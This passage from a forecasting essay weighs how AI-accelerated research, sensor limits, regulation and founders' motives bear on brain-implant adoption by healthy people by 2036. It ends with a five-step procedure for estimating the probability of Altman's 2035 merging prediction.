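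AI research has already sped up. METR, an independent evaluator, estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the increase probably came from AI helping with the research. This is the best evidence that "twenty years in ten" can happen in some field, but it concerns software, where researchers can test an idea in hours without waiting for patients to recover from surgery.

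Implants depend partly on software, as T15's does, and better AI could get more out of the same electrodes. It might also make weaker sensors good enough, so that users would need less surgery or none. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) gives this as one of the reasons for the investment. OpenAI expects AI to interpret a person's intent from "limited and noisy signals", and also to speed up the biology and engineering.

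Researchers have already used AI and MRI brain scans to reconstruct pictures of what people were looking at. Aleph's *Ultrasound imaging of the brain* (2026) says this work inspired the company's attempt to get comparable detail from a wearable device. In June 2026 Aleph published a three-dimensional ultrasound image of the blood vessels in a living human brain, taken through the intact skull. This is a real achievement, but the image does not show what the person was thinking. Blood flow increases around neurons when they fire, so a wearable scanner would still detect their activity indirectly, as Facebook's cap did.

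Funding has also grown. Merge Labs' $252 million is nearly four times the $65 million that DARPA planned to spend on its million-neuron implant. *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman raises $252 million for brain computer interface venture*, from Tom's Hardware, ranks the company second only to Neuralink among American efforts, but describes it as a research outfit that doesn't yet have a prototype. *The pieces are finally in place* (Constantin, 2026) reports that another start-up, Bridge Neurotech, raised $13.5 million in October to read the brain with ultrasound, without surgery.

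The enthusiasts' argument is strongest against counting from 1964. For most of the 62 years since then, the field had few researchers, little money and computers that could not have decoded speech, so a year in the 1970s is poor evidence about a year in the 2030s. Anyone who accepts this argument should raise the estimate, but the size of the increase depends on which parts of the work were holding the field back.

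### What faster research can't shorten

It takes ten years to observe whether an implant lasts ten years in a person. Engineers can age materials artificially in the laboratory, and AI may learn to predict which electrodes will fail, but a regulator asked to approve surgery on healthy people will want to see how earlier recipients fared. Arbaugh has had his implant longer than any other Neuralink patient, and in December 2036 he will have had it for just under 13 years. For sales of an enhancement implant to reach a million by 2036, they would have to begin around 2031, and a regulator approving the implant that year would have less than eight years of Neuralink's human data.

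Merge Labs' approach avoids electrodes in brain tissue but requires a gene therapy that doesn't exist. Core Memory reports that no current therapy could spread widely enough through the brain, and that making enough for one adult would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. At $200,000 each, treating a million people would cost $200 billion. AI could well help design a better therapy, but patients would still have to take it and researchers would have to monitor them for delayed harm. That monitoring would have to last especially long for a treatment that permanently alters healthy neurons.

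Optogenetics, a way of switching chosen nerve cells on and off with light, gives an idea of how long such technology takes to reach patients. Inside BCI's *Nobel laureate Karl Deisseroth says light-based brain-computer interfaces will take a little* (2026) reports that Deisseroth shared the 2026 Nobel Prize in medicine for optogenetics. The early experiments date from the mid-2000s. The FDA expects to decide in the first half of 2027, more than twenty years after those experiments, on an optogenetic injection meant to restore sight in people with severe vision loss. Deisseroth said that light could in principle replace electrodes in a brain interface, but that this would probably take a little time to build.

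A better decoder also can't recover information that a sensor never picked up. Buntz notes that ultrasound loses resolution when it passes through the skull, which is why the clearest results so far have come from people with part of the skull removed. More computing power can clean up a signal, and Aleph's image is an impressive example, but nobody has shown that the signal through an intact skull contains enough information to decode a person's words as fast as they speak.

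Some of the visible progress in brain implants has been in packaging rather than performance. In April 2021 Neuralink released a video of a monkey playing the game Pong with its mind. Stanford University's *Brain implants could be the next computer mouse* points out that Matt Nagle, a BrainGate volunteer, had played it the same way in 2005. Neuralink's implant was new because it was a wireless disc under the skin, which replaced the cables coming out of the head. Such improvements matter a great deal to users, and AI can help engineers design them, but surgeons still have to implant each new version in a person's skull.

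AI is still likely to bring good restorative implants sooner. *Superintelligence, Superintimate* (2026) makes the same prediction and calls neural interfaces one of the most transformative uses of AI in the coming decade. The uses it describes are restoring speech, giving paralysed people control of their surroundings, and treating disorders that drugs don't help. These patients already want the device and will accept its risks, so better technology can reach them quickly. Healthy people, however, lack a reason to have an implant.

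### Does keeping up with AI give people a reason?

Musk thinks a faster link to computers would keep people and AI working together. People send information to computers slowly, by typing or speaking, and Fortune reports his worry that AI will get "bored" waiting for them. Altman argued in 2017 that two species will fight if both want to be dominant and only one can be, so it would be better for humans and AI to form one team. Blania told Core Memory that he had come to see a brain interface as at least as important as human-level AI.

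These motives explain why founders start companies and investors fund them, but they are weaker predictors of how many people will have implant surgery. Preventing a conflict between humans and AI would benefit everyone, with or without an implant, so each person could leave the surgery to others. Implants would sell by giving their users an advantage over people without them.

An implant that only sent instructions faster would give little advantage, and less as AI improves. At 160 words a minute, a 20-word request takes under eight seconds to say. In 2020 a computer could do little with such a request. METR reported in November 2026 that public models could complete, about half the time, some software tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. An implant that sent the request instantly would save less than eight seconds on such a task. Buntz quotes Altman as wanting to "think something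 and have ChatGPT respond to it", perhaps with a "read-only" device. That would be convenient and private, but a person who can talk or type already has most of the benefit.

The better case for an implant is that it could help people take information in. If an AI system does a week's work overnight, the slow part is for a person to understand and check it. An implant that helped someone absorb a long report in a minute would be very useful, but it is much further off. Buntz distinguishes reading intentions, which implants now do well, from writing lasting skills into the brain, which they can't do. The closest result is a memory implant that improved recall by about 37 percent on specific tasks in people with epilepsy. That is encouraging for patients with poor memories, but it isn't evidence that the device would improve a healthy memory beyond its normal range.

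To let people keep up with AI, an implant would have to improve their judgement. Faster communication would not necessarily be enough. Chess programs overtook human players because they chose better moves, not because people were slow to announce theirs. Where AI is better than a person at a task, adding the person often makes the result worse, and a quicker connection would not fix that.

If a brain implant ever did give people an advantage, Musk's motive could become powerful very quickly. People whose colleagues or competitors had the implant would feel pressure to get it, and adoption could grow far faster than it did for cochlear implants. Olson (2026) reports in *Boosting Your Brain With a Chip Carries a Price* that Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's work on superintelligence, wants to delay having children until Neuralink or something like it can augment their intelligence. Wang is hardly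 typical, and his wish commits nobody to surgery yet, but it shows that some people want the advantage badly enough to plan around it.

AI that works well outside the body may also satisfy people who would otherwise want an implant. The Nation (2026) quotes Altman saying OpenAI wants to build "tools to augment and elevate people", and contrasts this with his earlier talk of merging. Such tools can augment people without touching the brain, and as they improve, an implant must offer more to justify surgery.

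A million healthy users by December 2036 looks about 1 percent likely. That is far below the formula's 14 to 41 percent, mainly because a device must be built, work on healthy brains, be approved for sale and reach a million people, all within ten years. A much lower estimate would be overconfident, because AI is improving quickly and a device that needed an injection but no surgery could spread faster than any implant has.

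### A procedure for the next forecast

The same approach works for other forecasts of merging. Altman's suggestion for 2035 is a good test case because it is vague but has a date.

1. *Split the claim.* The suggestion contains two events, a high-bandwidth interface and people who choose to "plug in". Suppose "high-bandwidth" means 100 bits per second, ten times today's best cursor scores, and "some people" means at least 100 with no medical need, all by the end of 2035. Anyone who prefers other thresholds can change them, but should do so before looking at the answer.

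2. *Choose the reference class.* For the interface alone, Fye and colleagues' success rate of 38 to 39 percent for technology forecasts up to ten years ahead is a reasonable upper figure. The six prominent forecasts of enhancement and copied brains whose dates have passed all missed. The rule of succession can handle a count of cases too, by adding one to the successes and two to the total, which gives 1/8, or about 12 percent. The class of all technologies is larger but less similar, and the class of merging forecasts is similar but tiny and full of famous failures. Something near the middle, 25 percent, is a sensible start.

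3. *Adjust for causes that have changed.* Each adjustment should name a delay and say why it will be shorter or longer than before. Better decoding and more money are reasons to go up. The need for new sensors is a reason to go down, since software can't get 100 bits per second from a signal that doesn't contain them. These roughly cancel out, which leaves 25 percent. "AI changes everything" names no delay, so it earns no adjustment, and neither does "people have always been wrong about this".

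4. *State a probability.* If the interface exists by 2035, it will probably be in a few patients, and there may be only a year or two left for healthy people to get it. A one-in-five chance of 100 healthy users seems generous. Multiplying 25 percent by one-fifth gives 5 percent for the whole forecast. If Altman had meant only that a few patients would have such an interface, the answer would be 25 percent, which is why the claim has to be split first.

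5. *Name the evidence that would move it.* The most useful sign would be a registered trial of a brain interface in healthy volunteers by the end of 2030. If Altman's forecast is going to come true, there is perhaps an 80 percent chance of seeing such a trial by then, and if it isn't, perhaps 10 percent. Seeing one should raise the estimate from 5 percent to about 30 (0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04, against 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.095). Seeing none should lower it to about 1 percent. A patient who communicates silently at more than 160 words a minute would also be a reason to raise it, as would a scanner that decodes sentences in real time through an intact skull. If Merge Labs gave up the interface for a wristband or a medical scanner, as Facebook and Kernel changed their products, the estimate should fall.
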